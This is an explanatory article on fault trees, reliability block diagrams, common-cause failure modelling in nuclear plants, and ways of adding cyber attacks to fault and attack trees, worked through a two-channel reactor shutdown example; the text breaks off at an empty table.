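# Fault Trees and Reliability Block Diagrams for Cyber-Physical Risk, and the Problem of Common-Cause Failure

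## How do fault trees and reliability block diagrams calculate the risk of a system?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one failure of a system back to the part failures that could cause it. A reliability block diagram shows which combinations of working parts are enough to keep the system working. Engineers need these diagrams because a well-built system rarely fails completely, so nobody has statistics on complete failures, while relays, pumps and valves fail often enough to count. The diagram shows how to calculate the system's probability of failure from those of its parts.

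In a cyber-physical system, computers and networks sense and control physical equipment, as in a power plant, an electricity grid or a factory. Engineers have begun to include cyber attacks on such systems in the same diagrams as broken relays. Whether the calculations remain valid with attacks included depends largely on the assumption that the failures at the bottom of the diagram are independent of each other.

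### From missiles to reactors

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree for the US Air Force to examine how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident. Ericson (1999) says H. Watson of Bell Labs developed it with A. Mearns. The Bell Labs study is dated September 15, 1962. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about a year later, reprints the study's chapters on method and adds ground rules for the contractors who had to build trees for their own equipment. Boeing told them to treat failures as random and defined a fault as a malfunction from any cause "excluding human intervention", which ruled out sabotage.

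According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back. NASA then avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry took up quantitative risk analysis after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and in 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a *Fault Tree Handbook* that engineers in other fields also adopted.

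In nuclear plants, fault trees are part of a larger calculation called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). A PRA begins with an initiating event, such as a fire or a burst pipe, and traces the sequences that could follow, depending on which safety systems work and whether the core melts. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it. When a step is the failure of a whole system, the analyst calculates its probability with a fault tree. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a PRA for the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

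### Gates and blocks

Bell Labs explained the method with a household water heater, and the example still serves. The failure to explain is a burst tank. Engineers call this the top event. For the tank to burst, the flame must stay on and the relief valve must stay shut. In the tree that "and" becomes an AND gate, whose output happens only if all its inputs happen. The flame stays on if the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller, or the controller fails to act on the gas valve, or the gas valve fails to close. That is an OR gate, for which one input is enough. The four failures at the bottom of the tree are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. With a plus sign for "or" and multiplication for "and", the tree fits on one line:

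burst = relief valve × (sensor + controller + gas valve)

Many trees also use a voting gate, whose output happens when at least k of its N inputs happen. Each event either happens or does not, so a half-open valve has to count as one or the other. A standard tree also does not represent the order of events, which can matter. *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015) gives the example of a switch that can fail harmlessly after it has brought in a spare part, but not before. Dynamic fault trees extend the method with gates for such sequences.

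A simpler system will do for most of what follows. A reactor has two redundant shutdown channels, A and B. Either can detect trouble and order a shutdown. A single valve, V, carries out the order. Let the letters also stand for the failures of these parts, with probabilities per demand (that is, each time the reactor needs to shut down) of

P(A) = P(B) = 0.001 and P(V) = 0.000001.

The fault tree has "the reactor does not shut down" at the top. Below that is an OR gate with two inputs. One is the basic event V, and the other is an AND gate whose inputs are the basic events A and B.

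In the reliability block diagram, a line from the left splits into two branches, one through a block for channel A and the other through a block for channel B. The branches then rejoin, and the line continues through a block for the valve (V) to the right edge. The system works if a path of working parts crosses the diagram from left to right. The two possible paths are through A and V and through B and V.

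The two drawings express the same logic and give the same result. A path crosses the block diagram when the valve and at least one channel work. The fault tree shows the opposite condition, in which the valve fails or both channels fail. Blocks in parallel correspond to an AND gate, because all of them must fail for the system to fail, and blocks in series correspond to an OR gate, because any one failure is enough. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (Ahmed, Hasan and Tahar, 2016) gives the standard formulas. The probability that a series works is the product of the probabilities that its parts work, and the probability that a parallel group works is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that its parts fail. The two channels together therefore work with probability 1 − 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.999999. Multiplying by 0.999999 for the valve gives 0.999998000001, so the system fails about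 2 times in a million demands. If the reactor needs to shut down once a year, that is about two failures in a million years.

A reliability block diagram represents the logic of a particular failure, not the physical layout of the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fuel system with two parallel lines to a motor and two valves in series in each line. If the top event is "no fuel when needed", the system fails when each line has at least one valve stuck closed. If the top event is "the flow cannot be shut off", it fails when both valves in the same line are stuck open. Adding the second valve to a line makes the first failure more likely and the second less likely. The analyst therefore needs a separate fault tree and a differently shaped block diagram for each top event.

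Fault trees and reliability block diagrams are interchangeable, and software converts one into the other, so the choice is mostly a matter of convenience. Fault trees have some advantages in safety work because people agree more easily on what counts as failure than on what counts as success, and because failure probabilities are usually small, which permits approximations that do not work for probabilities close to 1.

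### Finding the minimal cut sets

A cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. The shutdown system has two minimal cut sets, {V} and {A, B}. The set {A, V} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because V alone causes the top event.

For three parts anyone can see this by looking. For a real plant the analyst, or a program, has to derive the cut sets by Boolean algebra, the algebra of statements that are either true or false. The shutdown system shows how, if it is drawn a little less cleverly. Suppose that the analyst works channel by channel and counts the valve as part of each channel. The top event is then an AND gate over "channel A does not deliver a shutdown" and "channel B does not deliver a shutdown", and V appears under both. The derivation starts at the top and replaces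 each gate by its inputs:

1. Top = (channel A does not deliver) × (channel B does not deliver)
2. Top = (A + V) × (B + V)
3. Top = AB + AV + VB + VV
4. VV is just V, because an event that happens "and" happens is the same event. So Top = AB + AV + VB + V
5. AV and VB drop out, because V alone is already enough. So Top = V + AB

The result is the same two minimal cut sets as before.

An analyst who skips steps 4 and 5 might calculate a probability for each channel, about 0.001001, and multiply the two as if they had nothing in common. The result is about 1 in a million, half the true figure. Boeing's plan proves the general rule that calculating gate by gate gives a probability that is correct or too high when branches that share an event meet at an OR gate, and too low when they meet at an AND gate. Ruijters and Stoelinga use the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same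 event with probability 0.1. The gate's output also has probability 0.1, but multiplying the inputs gives 0.01.

Boeing added a warning that applies to the shutdown system. An analyst who leaves the valve out of both channels omits half of the system's risk from the calculation, because the channels share the valve. The analyst might leave it out because it looks negligible within each channel, where it is a thousand times less likely to fail than the channel's own electronics.

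The list of cut sets is useful even before the analyst assigns any probabilities. A set with one member is a single point of failure. A set of several identical parts, such as three valves of the same make, may give less protection than it appears to, because a common cause could make them all fail together. *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute (Weglian, 2026), also recommends using the list to check the tree for errors. Two similar trains of equipment should have similar cut sets, and if they don't, the analyst has probably drawn the tree incorrectly.

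### From cut sets to a probability

The quickest way to quantify a tree is to multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add up the results. For the shutdown system:

P(V) + P(A) × P(B) = 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000002

This is the rare-event approximation. It double-counts cases where both cut sets occur together, which makes almost no difference when the events are rare.

Nuclear analysts more often use the min-cut upper bound. They take the probability that each cut set does not happen, multiply these together, and subtract from 1:

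1 − (1 − 0.000001) × (1 − 0.000001) = 0.000001999999

When basic events are independent, this result is exact if no event belongs to more than one cut set, as here. If cut sets share events, the result is somewhat too high.

An exact calculation for any tree requires another representation. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the basic events, arranged so that every route through it ends in "system failed" or "system works". For the shutdown system, begin with the valve. If it has failed, the system has failed. If not, check channel A. If A works, the system works; if A has failed, the answer depends on B. The probability follows by adding up the routes that end in failure:

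P(V) + (1 − P(V)) × P(A) × P(B) = 0.000001 + 0.999999 × 0.000001 = 0.000001999999

No double counting can occur, because any state of the system follows exactly one route.

The choice between these methods matters only when failures are common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give two examples. In one, a computer needs two of its three memory units, each of which fails with probability 0.1. In the other, a system has ten independent minimal cut sets, each with probability 0.1.

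| Method | Shutdown system | Two of three memory units fail | Ten separate cut sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare-event sum | 0.000002 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Min-cut upper bound | 0.000001999999 | 0.0297 | 0.65 |
| Exact | 0.000001999999 | 0.028 | 0.65 |

Analysts still approximate because exact calculations can become too large. A binary decision diagram can grow exponentially with the number of basic events, and its size depends heavily on the order in which it tests them. Finding the best order is itself an intractable problem for large trees. The number of minimal cut sets can also become very large, so programs drop those below some cutoff probability. Weglian points out that dropping cut sets makes the total too low while the upper bound makes it too high, and that the analyst cannot tell at which cutoff one error overtakes the other. The overcounting is very small for failure probabilities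 below 0.001, but it can become significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets.

These calculations need a probability for each basic event, which usually comes from a failure rate. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt when λt is small. The Bell Labs study gives the example of a circuit with a rate of 250 failures per billion hours. Its probability of failing within 30,000 hours is 0.0075, so one would expect about 75 out of 10,000 such circuits to fail in that time.

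The risk from safety equipment that mostly stands idle depends heavily on how long a failure goes unnoticed. Bell Labs calculated this effect for two devices that must both fail to cause harm, where the crew inspects only one of them and repairs it when necessary. One inspection halfway through the period lowers the probability of joint failure by 25 percent, and nine evenly spaced inspections lower it by 45 percent. Even instant detection lowers it by only 50 percent, because the other device is still unchecked. The reduction is the same whether the crew inspects the more reliable device or the less reliable one.

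The Bell Labs engineers distrusted the precision of such numbers. They called them useful for "pinpointing critical areas" but complained that people put faith in probabilities once they exist, "forgetting their shaky foundations". A tree contains only the faults that its author considered realistic. Stamatelatos and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that a top-event probability of one in a billion or lower is fictitious and generally shows that the analyst has missed likelier ways for the system to fail.

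### Which part matters most

When the total is this uncertain, a ranking of the parts may be more useful than the total. The most common ranking uses Fussell-Vesely importance, the fraction of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing a given event. For V it is 0.000001 / 0.000002 = 0.5, and it is also 0.5 for A and for B. These values add up to more than 1 because A and B share a cut set. By this measure, a perfect valve and a perfect channel would be equally good investments, since each would halve the risk.

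Another measure, risk achievement worth, gives very different results. It is the factor by which the top event's probability rises if a given event is certain to happen. If channel A is out of action, the system depends on B and V, and its failure probability rises from 0.000002 to 0.001001, a factor of about 500. If the valve is out of action, the system has failed, so the factor is 500,000. Weglian notes that making a part more reliable does not lower this number. Lowering it requires a design change, such as a second valve or a different way to stop the reactor. Fussell-Vesely importance is the natural guide for deciding what to maintain better, but risk achievement worth seems more relevant where an adversary might cause the event.

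### Where the calculation assumes independence

Two events are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other. The common statement that fault trees assume independent failures is true but vague, and this vagueness leads to opposite kinds of error.

The independence assumption applies to basic events, not to subsystems. Ruijters and Stoelinga assume that basic events fail independently, but note that the failures of gates are not independent if the gates share parts of the tree. In the channel-by-channel version of the shutdown system, for example, both channels include the valve and are therefore dependent, but the tree still gives the right answer after Boolean reduction. A power supply that feeds both channels is handled the same way. The analyst enters it as a basic event under each channel, and Boolean reduction turns it into a cut set with one member.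 Fault trees can therefore account for shared dependencies, provided that the analyst knows about them and includes them in the tree.

It also helps to see which steps of the calculation use the assumption. Deriving V + AB does not, since that is logic and involves no probabilities. Adding the probabilities of the two cut sets does not need it either: Stamatelatos and colleagues show that the sum at an OR gate is never too low, however the inputs depend on each other. The step that needs independence is the multiplication inside {A, B}. In general the probability that both channels fail is

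P(A) × P(B, given that A has failed)

and only if the failures are independent may the analyst write P(B) for the second factor. If B always failed when A did, that factor would be 1 instead of 0.001. The system would then fail about once in 1,000 demands, 500 times as often as calculated. The "exact" calculation by binary decision diagram offers no protection here, because it contains the same multiplication.

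The independence assumption matters in cut sets with several members, which come from redundancy in the design. The more redundancy a design has, the more factors of 0.001 the analyst multiplies together, and the more the result depends on the failures being independent. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2021), in *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, calculate the risk for a container with several seals, an example they adapted from the NASA handbook. For the seals to fail separately, a metal seal, a fused plug and at least two of three compression seals must all fail, which has a probability of about 3 in a trillion. In the tree's only other branch, a single cause defeats the seals and a contamination tape also fails. That branch has a probability of 1 in a million, more than 300,000 times higher, and accounts for practically all of the container's risk.

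## How do reliability engineers model failures that share a cause?

In the container example, the cause that could defeat all the seals at once had its own place in the tree. Engineers do the same with any shared part or event they can name, which is called explicit modelling. They cannot name every cause that redundant parts share, so they account for the rest with a parameter, which they usually estimate from past failures. This is called parametric modelling. Both methods use the same algebra, but explicit modelling requires knowledge of the particular system, while parametric modelling requires data on joint failures. Those data are scarce for pumps and diesel generators and scarcer still for digital controls.

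### Shared parts that the analyst can name

Suppose that one power supply, S, feeds both channels of the shutdown system and fails once in 100,000 demands, so that P(S) = 0.00001. A channel now fails if its own electronics fail or if the power supply fails, and the expression reduces as it did for the valve:

Top = V + (A + S) × (B + S) = V + S + AB

The probability is 0.000001 + 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000012, or 12 in a million. The power supply accounts for ten of the twelve.

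An analyst who works branch by branch gets a failure probability of 0.00101 for each channel, multiplies the two, and adds the valve's failure probability. The result is about 2 in a million, practically the same as with a perfect power supply.

Digital controls make such shared parts more common, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes in *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (NUREG/CR-7313, June 2026). Analog controls typically have a separate circuit for each function and share little more than power supplies and cable routes. Digital controls run many functions on the same processors and send their data over the same links, so one digital failure can disable several pumps, valves or whole systems. The NRC calls this an "external" common-cause failure. In an "internal" one, redundant digital channels fail together.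 An external failure belongs in the fault tree as an ordinary dependency. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, therefore advise analysts to model digital dependencies explicitly where possible rather than force them into a single parameter meant for hardware.

Some shared causes are events outside the equipment. Between 2006 and 2020, US plants recorded 21 common-cause failures from extreme environmental stress and about 64 independent ones. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, calculate that a failure from such stress is about ten times as likely as an average failure to disable both components in a pair. Analysts currently treat these as random failures that might follow any initiating event. But debris that clogs a plant's water intake may both start an accident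 and disable the pumps needed to deal with it. Wishart and colleagues therefore want analysts to model such failures as consequences of the initiating event, as they already do for fires and floods.

### Root causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure has a root cause, which makes a part fail, and a coupling factor, which exposes other parts to the same cause. Redundant parts may be coupled because they share a design, a room, or a maintenance crew and procedure.

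Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from the guidance for the US failure database. Humid air from a steam leak enters a pump's control cabinet, which maintenance workers had not sealed properly, and the pump fails. A second pump would survive if it stood in another room or if a more careful crew had sealed its cabinet. Both pumps fail if they share the room and the bad maintenance.

The example also shows why it's hard to identify a single cause. The database allows only one per event, usually the most immediate, which here is the humidity. For 434 common-cause failures at US plants from 1997 to 2020, Wishart and colleagues report that a given cause usually spreads through several coupling factors, and that the same factor can spread different causes.

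Removing one coupling factor may therefore leave others in place. Diesel generators of different makes are less likely to share a design flaw, but the NRC notes that they will probably still share an environment and maintenance practices. For this reason, it says analysts can in most cases justify keeping them in one common-cause group, the set of parts they treat as exposed to the same causes of failure.

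### The beta factor

The simplest parametric model divides each part's failures into those that it suffers alone and those that also take out its redundant twins. Let Q be the total probability that a channel fails, 0.001 in the shutdown system. Then

Q = Q(own causes) + Q(shared causes)

The beta factor, β, is the shared fraction:

β = Q(shared causes) / Q

It follows that the shared part is βQ and the rest is (1 − β)Q. In the fault tree, the analyst replaces basic event A by an OR gate with two inputs, A′ for the channel's own failures and C for the shared ones. Basic event B becomes an OR gate over B′ and the same C. From there the algebra is that of the power supply:

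Top = V + (A′ + C) × (B′ + C) = V + C + A′B′

P(Top) = P(V) + βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If 5 percent of channel failures are shared, so that β = 0.05, this is

0.000001 + 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.0000519

The system, here without the separate power supply S, fails about 52 times in a million demands, about 26 times as often as the independent calculation gave. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 demands, and only the rate at which they fail together has changed.

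Even a much smaller beta would matter. Shared failures contribute βQ and coincidences of independent failures contribute about Q², so the two are equal when β = Q, which is 0.001 for the shutdown system. The independent calculation is therefore a good approximation only if far fewer than one in 1,000 channel failures are shared. This condition becomes stricter as the parts become more reliable.

A beta factor does not correct an incomplete fault tree. The US database leaves out failures of supporting systems that a plant's PRA should already contain, so a beta factor estimated from such data does not include power supply failures. With both the beta factor and the power supply in the tree, the total is about 62 in a million.

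### Alpha factors for larger groups

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel in the group. This is necessarily true for a group of two, but it is a drastic assumption for a group of three because it implies that the third channel adds almost no protection. At β = 0.05, adding a third identical channel lowers the shutdown system's failure probability only from 51.9 to 51.0 in a million.

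Many shared causes disable only some of the parts. The alpha-factor model, which US nuclear plants commonly use, gives each possible number of failed parts its own parameter. In a group of m parts, α₁ is the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one part, α₂ the fraction that involve exactly two, and so on up to αₘ. The analyst converts these fractions into Qₖ, the probability that a failure event disables one particular set of k parts and no others. For channels A, B and D, the tree has separate basic events for the pairs AB, AD and BD and for the triple ABD.

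The conversion depends on how the plants behind the data test their equipment. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, gives both versions. If crews test the parts one at a time in rotation (staggered testing),

Qₖ = αₖ × Q / C(m−1, k−1)

and if they test all the parts together (non-staggered testing),

Qₖ = k × (αₖ / αₜ) × Q / C(m−1, k−1), where αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ

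C(m−1, k−1) is the number of sets of k parts, from a group of m, that include a given part. In a group of three, channel A belongs to two pairs and one triple.

The test schedule changes how many chances a crew has to find each kind of failure. At many plants, when a part fails a staggered test, the crew immediately tests the others. A full rotation through two parts then gives the crew two chances to find a failure that affects both, but only one chance to find an independent failure of each part. Joint failures therefore make up a larger share of the recorded events than they would if the crew tested both parts together.

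Suppose that of 100 failure events in groups of three channels, 95 involve one channel, 3 involve two, and 2 involve all three, while Q is again 0.001. The probability of a triple failure is then 0.02 × 0.001, or 20 in a million, if the data come from staggered tests, and 56 in a million if they come from non-staggered tests.

A single beta also doesn't capture the effect of the system's design. With the staggered figures, each pair of channels fails from a shared cause 15 times in a million demands. If one working channel is enough to shut down the reactor, losing a pair rarely prevents shutdown, and shared causes contribute about 20 failures per million demands. If shutdown needs two of the three channels, losing any pair prevents it, and the contribution rises to 3 × 15 + 20 = 65 per million demands. To account for this difference, a Norwegian handbook for offshore oil and gas, which the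 NRC reviews, multiplies beta by 0.5 if one channel of three is enough and by 2 if the system needs two.

For a group of two, the staggered formula reduces to Q₂ = α₂Q, so α₂ is simply the beta factor.

### Where the parameters come from

Because joint failures are rare, several countries began pooling their data on them in 1994 through the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange. Its members operate 202 reactor units, about 48 percent of the world's total. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, count 2,197 events in about 209,000 group-years, where a group-year is one year of experience with one group of similar parts. That is about one event per group per century. In 173 events every part in the group failed, and in another 267 at least two parts failed but not all. Most of the other events involved parts that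 were only impaired. The US database also includes parts that had not failed but, by the NRC's criteria, would have failed on demand.

Centrifugal pumps and diesel generators accounted for 84 of the 173 complete failures. The most common cause of complete failures was human action in design or operation, not faulty manufacturing. This makes sense because a crew that misunderstands a maintenance procedure is likely to repeat the mistake on every pump in the group. Chatri and colleagues suggest having different people test and maintain redundant parts.

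The exchange has also begun to collect joint failures of different types of components, and has nine so far. Parametric models leave these out because they group similar components, but attackers have also disabled different types of devices through something the devices shared.

Estimating parameters from such records takes considerable judgement. Countries differ in what they require plants to report, and the database may draw the boundary of a "pump" differently from the plant's PRA. Chatri and colleagues estimated parameters from the data on pumps and diesel generators and got values similar to published ones, but some of the data sets mixed groups with significantly different failure rates.

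Degonish shows how little evidence can support a parameter. The US data on diesel generators that failed to start contain about 145 independent failures and one joint failure. The estimated probability that a shared cause stops both diesels in a pair from starting ranges from 13 to 32 in a million, depending only on what the analyst assumes about testing. For diesels that start but fail to take up their load, the data contain two events, and neither counts as a full joint failure. In one, two diesels out of four failed. A plant with only two of those four would have a one in six chance of having both failed ones, so for a two-diesel plant the event counts as one sixth of a joint failure. The other event involved only slight impairment and counts as about 1/600.

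These add up to 0.17 of a joint failure. The analyst combines this with a generic starting estimate, drawn from many kinds of component and weighted as 0.47 of a joint failure. Nearly three quarters of the evidence that two diesels will jointly fail to take up load therefore comes from components in general.

Dividing the data by cause leaves even fewer events for each estimate. The NRC wants cause-specific alpha factors for judging real incidents. If poor maintenance has disabled one diesel generator, for example, analysts need the probability that it would have disabled the other too. Wishart and colleagues reviewed the existing set and found that about a quarter of the entries have an error factor above 20, which means roughly that the true value could be 20 times higher or lower than the central estimate. For 5 percent of entries, the error factor exceeds 10,000. They recommend dropping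 every entry above 20 and asking experts for an estimate if a model needs one. They also found events with different causes listed in different records, such as a manufacturing defect in one and wear in another.

When engineers have no usable records, they score the design. They use tables in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, to give credit for defences such as physical separation and different designs. The score, combined with how often and how thoroughly the system tests itself, determines a beta factor, which the engineer then adjusts for the amount of redundancy. The standard has one beta for dangerous failures that go undetected and a usually lower one for those that diagnostics can catch, because diagnostics may reveal the first failure before the others follow. The NRC points out that the scores rest on engineering judgement because field data are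 lacking, and that the method covers hardware but does not explicitly cover software.

### Digital control systems

For NUREG/CR-7313, Idaho National Laboratory examined whether US operating experience could supply these parameters for digital controls. It searched two collections, the first of which holds the reports that plants must send to the NRC after significant events. Of 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023, 43 concerned digital controls, 23 of them hardware failures and 20 software failures. Digital failures caused 19 of about 340 unexpected reactor shutdowns in that period.

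The second collection is an industry database of more routine problems. The laboratory identified 636 potential digital failures in the database's records from 1997 to 2023. Of these, 489 involved hardware and 178 involved software, with 31 counted under both. The cause was unknown for 88.5 percent of the hardware failures and 61.2 percent of the software failures.

The laboratory could not estimate the reliability of digital components or their common-cause parameters from these data. Estimating a failure probability requires the number of failures and the number of opportunities to fail, and the databases supply only the number of failures. They do not consistently identify individual digital devices, and they do not record how many hours those devices ran or how often the plant needed them to operate. The laboratory considered using the hours and demands of the pumps and valves that the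 digital devices control, but that would leave out every digital device that never failed. The unknown causes are also an obstacle because nobody can tell whether two failures shared a cause if the records give no cause for either.

The international exchange has the same difficulty. It records ten common-cause failures of digital controls, five of them complete, in 59 group-years. Taken at face value, that is about 16 times the rate for the whole database, but the rate is almost meaningless with so little experience. Chatri and colleagues intend to use these events for qualitative lessons.

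An earlier study of US plants by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), summarised by the NRC, is more reassuring. Of 49 digital events in safety systems between 1987 and 2006, 27 involved a defect shared by redundant channels, but the whole system never failed. A shared defect does no harm until something triggers it. However, safety systems are rarely called upon, so the absence of failures is weaker evidence than it seems.

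Engineers and risk analysts disagree about whether a software defect should have a beta factor. Software does not wear out, and a defect causes the same misbehaviour every time certain conditions arise. Engineers call this a systematic event, and many of them hold that general statistics cannot give its probability because each defect is specific to its design. Risk analysts are more willing to estimate a probability from data, models or expert judgement. EPRI has proposed a compromise in which a plant first shows that it has dealt with systematic errors, then models the dependencies it knows about, and applies a factor of 0.05 to what remains. That factor comes from pooled data and is not supported for a plant that skips the first two steps.

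Other values are in use. The Norwegian offshore handbook gives 0.03 for hardwired safety systems, 0.05 for programmable ones and 0.07 for standard industrial controllers, based on updated estimates and expert judgement. A case study at Idaho National Laboratory used values of up to 0.21 for the processors that shut down a reactor. For identical software modules, analysts often assume a beta of 1. Applied to the shutdown system, with everything else unchanged, these values give:

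| Beta factor | Source of the value | System failures per million demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Independence | 2 |
| 0.03 | Offshore handbook, hardwired | 32 |
| 0.05 | Offshore handbook, programmable safety system; EPRI proposal | 52 |
| 0.07 | Offshore handbook, standard industrial controller | 72 |
| 0.21 | Idaho case study | 215 |
| 1 | Identical software, if software caused every channel failure | 1,001 |

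Once beta is above a few percent, the calculated failure probability of the redundant channels is little more than beta multiplied by the failure probability of one channel. The fault tree still shows that the valve and the power supply matter, but the result for the redundant channels depends mostly on the beta the analyst assumed. None of these parameters covers deliberate attacks, since the NRC left cybersecurity to separate study.

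### Simulating the causes

When past joint failures are too few to estimate dependence, engineers can instead calculate it from the physical processes that produce it. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method and applies it to a pair of emergency diesel generators.

The simulation models one way for the diesels to fail while running. A brass coupling in the turbocharger's oil line can crack from vibration, especially if a maintenance worker has fitted it slightly out of line. One part of the simulation models how the crack starts and grows. Another models inspections and repairs, including the chance that workers miss the crack or repair it badly. The two parts exchange results, so a bad repair speeds up the cracking and a longer crack changes what the inspectors find. The simulation covers 40 years in steps of 12 hours and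 records at each step how many of the two diesels have failed. Many runs with varied inputs give a distribution for α₂.

The mean was about 0.0023, one sixth of the 0.0138 that the industry uses for diesels. Most of the uncertainty came from the probability of a bad repair, and much less came from the physics of the crack. This agrees with the international data on human action, and plant staff can use it to decide where to intervene, which they cannot do with a parameter estimated from past events.

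The result from Bui and colleagues had little effect on the final parameter. They combined it with the industry value, weighting each by the number of past failures it represents. The coupling accounted for one of 52 recorded diesel failures, so the combined value was 0.0136, 1.6 percent below the industry value. Even if the simulation had found no dependence, the reduction would have been only 1.9 percent. If the coupling stands for a wider class of failures that includes three of the 52, the reduction is 4.8 percent. By comparison, the choice of testing assumption in Degonish's calculations changes the probability that both diesels fail while running by a factor of almost three.

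Simulating more mechanisms would increase the effect, but each one needs its own model and a lot of computing. Engineers build such simulations because they generally have no direct data on joint failures, so they also have none to check the results against. Bui and colleagues instead put bounds on the result by running several candidate models with uncertain inputs. This shows how far the known models disagree but cannot reveal a mechanism that all of them omit. A software defect does not grow like a crack, and so far the method simulates only hardware failures, not software failures or attacks.

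## How are attacks put into a fault tree?

The easiest way to put an attack into a fault tree is to treat it as one more cause of a failure already in the tree. The analyst replaces a basic event with an OR gate and places the original failure and the attack beneath it. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Brooke and Paige adapted fault trees to security in 2003, but recommended them for studying how a system fails rather than for calculating probabilities. In *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees* (2009), Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian did calculate probabilities, by giving one to each attack step and using the ordinary fault-tree formulas.

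Suppose that technicians program both channels of the shutdown system from the same engineering workstation. Let W be the event that an attacker takes over the workstation and loads software that stops both channels from ordering a shutdown. The analyst adds W as a possible cause of failure in each channel:

Top = V + (A + W) × (B + W) = V + W + AB

{W} is now a minimal cut set with one member, so the second channel gives no protection against this attack. As with the shared power supply, W adds its whole probability to the total. If that probability were 2 in a million per demand, W would contribute as much as all the random failures together. Engineers disagree about whether anyone can estimate such a probability, but identifying the cut set requires only the tree's logic.

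As with the power supply, the analyst has to enter the attack as the same event under both channels. With two separate events, "attack on channel A" and "attack on channel B", each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the tree would give about 2.2 system failures per million demands. With a single event W of the same probability, it gives 102 per million.

### Finding the attack events

*Combination of Safety and Security Analysis* (Steiner and Liggesmeyer, 2013) describes how to find where attacks belong in a fault tree. The analyst goes through the finished tree from the basic events upwards and looks for events that someone could also cause on purpose. Parts that communicate with the outside world deserve the most attention. The STRIDE checklist helps the analyst find possible attacks, such as spoofing (posing as a legitimate sender), tampering and denial of service. An analyst who rules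 out an attack should record why.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer's example is a car whose cruise control follows the vehicle in front. The car receives the other vehicle's speed by radio, and it may crash if the received speed is too high. The original tree had one cause for this, a wrong value with a probability of 0.015. Steiner and Liggesmeyer added two attacks, a spoofed sender and a tampered signal. The extended tree has 82 minimal cut sets for a crash. Fourteen have a single member, and most of those are attacks. Falsifying the distance between the cars is harder, because the car also measures distance with its own sensor, which the attacker has to deceive or jam too.

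They sort the cut sets into those with only random failures, those with only attacks, and mixed ones. A mixed cut set cannot be more probable than the random failures in it. If the workstation programmed only channel A, for example, W would appear only in the cut set {W, B}, whose probability is at most that of B, 0.001. This bound requires no estimate of the attacker's behaviour, but it is not very reassuring, because without attacks the shutdown system fails only 2 times in a million.

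In *Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of CFTs Taking Security Causes into Account* (2015), Steiner and Liggesmeyer rate the likelihood of each attack step as low, medium or high. They don't give attacks probabilities because the steps are not independent, since an attacker who succeeds at the first step will probably try the next. A cut set gets the rating of its least likely step, and the top event gets the rating of its most likely cut set. Random failures keep their probabilities, so the result consists of a probability and a rating.

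For an infusion pump that delivers painkillers, the pair is 1 in 10 million and "high". The probability comes almost entirely from one random fault in the pump unit, while the rating comes from an attack with two easy steps, plugging a cable into the pump and opening a remote-access service that requires no password. A single number would have hidden this difference. With pairs, however, the analyst often cannot rank two cut sets, for example when one has the higher probability and the other the higher rating. The pair for the top event can also be misleading. If one mixed cut set is rated (0.001, low) and another (0.000000001, high), the top event is rated about (0.001, high), which describes neither cut set.

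### Attack trees

When an attack takes several steps, the analyst can break it down in a separate attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top, attack steps at the bottom, and AND and OR gates between them. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, trace the idea to the "threat logic trees" of 1991 and show that, in their basic form, attack trees and fault trees are mathematically the same. In their example, a wooden gate may break because the planks rot, or because the hinges are iron, the air is humid and enough time passes. An intruder may get through by cracking the planks, or if the hinges are fragile and the intruder has a crowbar and enough strength. Both trees have the form a + bcd, with minimal cut sets {a} and {b, c, d}.

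The two kinds of tree differ once the analyst adds numbers, because an attacker chooses which attack to attempt. Suppose an OR gate has two inputs with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. If they are independent random failures, either or both may happen, and the gate's probability is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.65. If they are alternative attacks, the attacker picks the one more likely to succeed, and the probability of success is 0.5. For one small tree, Budde and colleagues calculate a probability of 0.455 if the events are failures and 0.35 if they are attacks.

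Taking the larger value assumes that the attacker gets only one try. If the attacker can fail unnoticed and then try the other way in, and the two attempts are independent, the chance of success is again 0.65. An analyst who uses the attack-tree rule for an attacker who can try both ways will underestimate the risk.

AND gates can differ too. Redundant parts age at the same time, but a lone burglar who has to switch off an alarm and quiet a dog may have to do one after the other, so the times add up. The usual rules are:

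| Quantity | OR gate | AND gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
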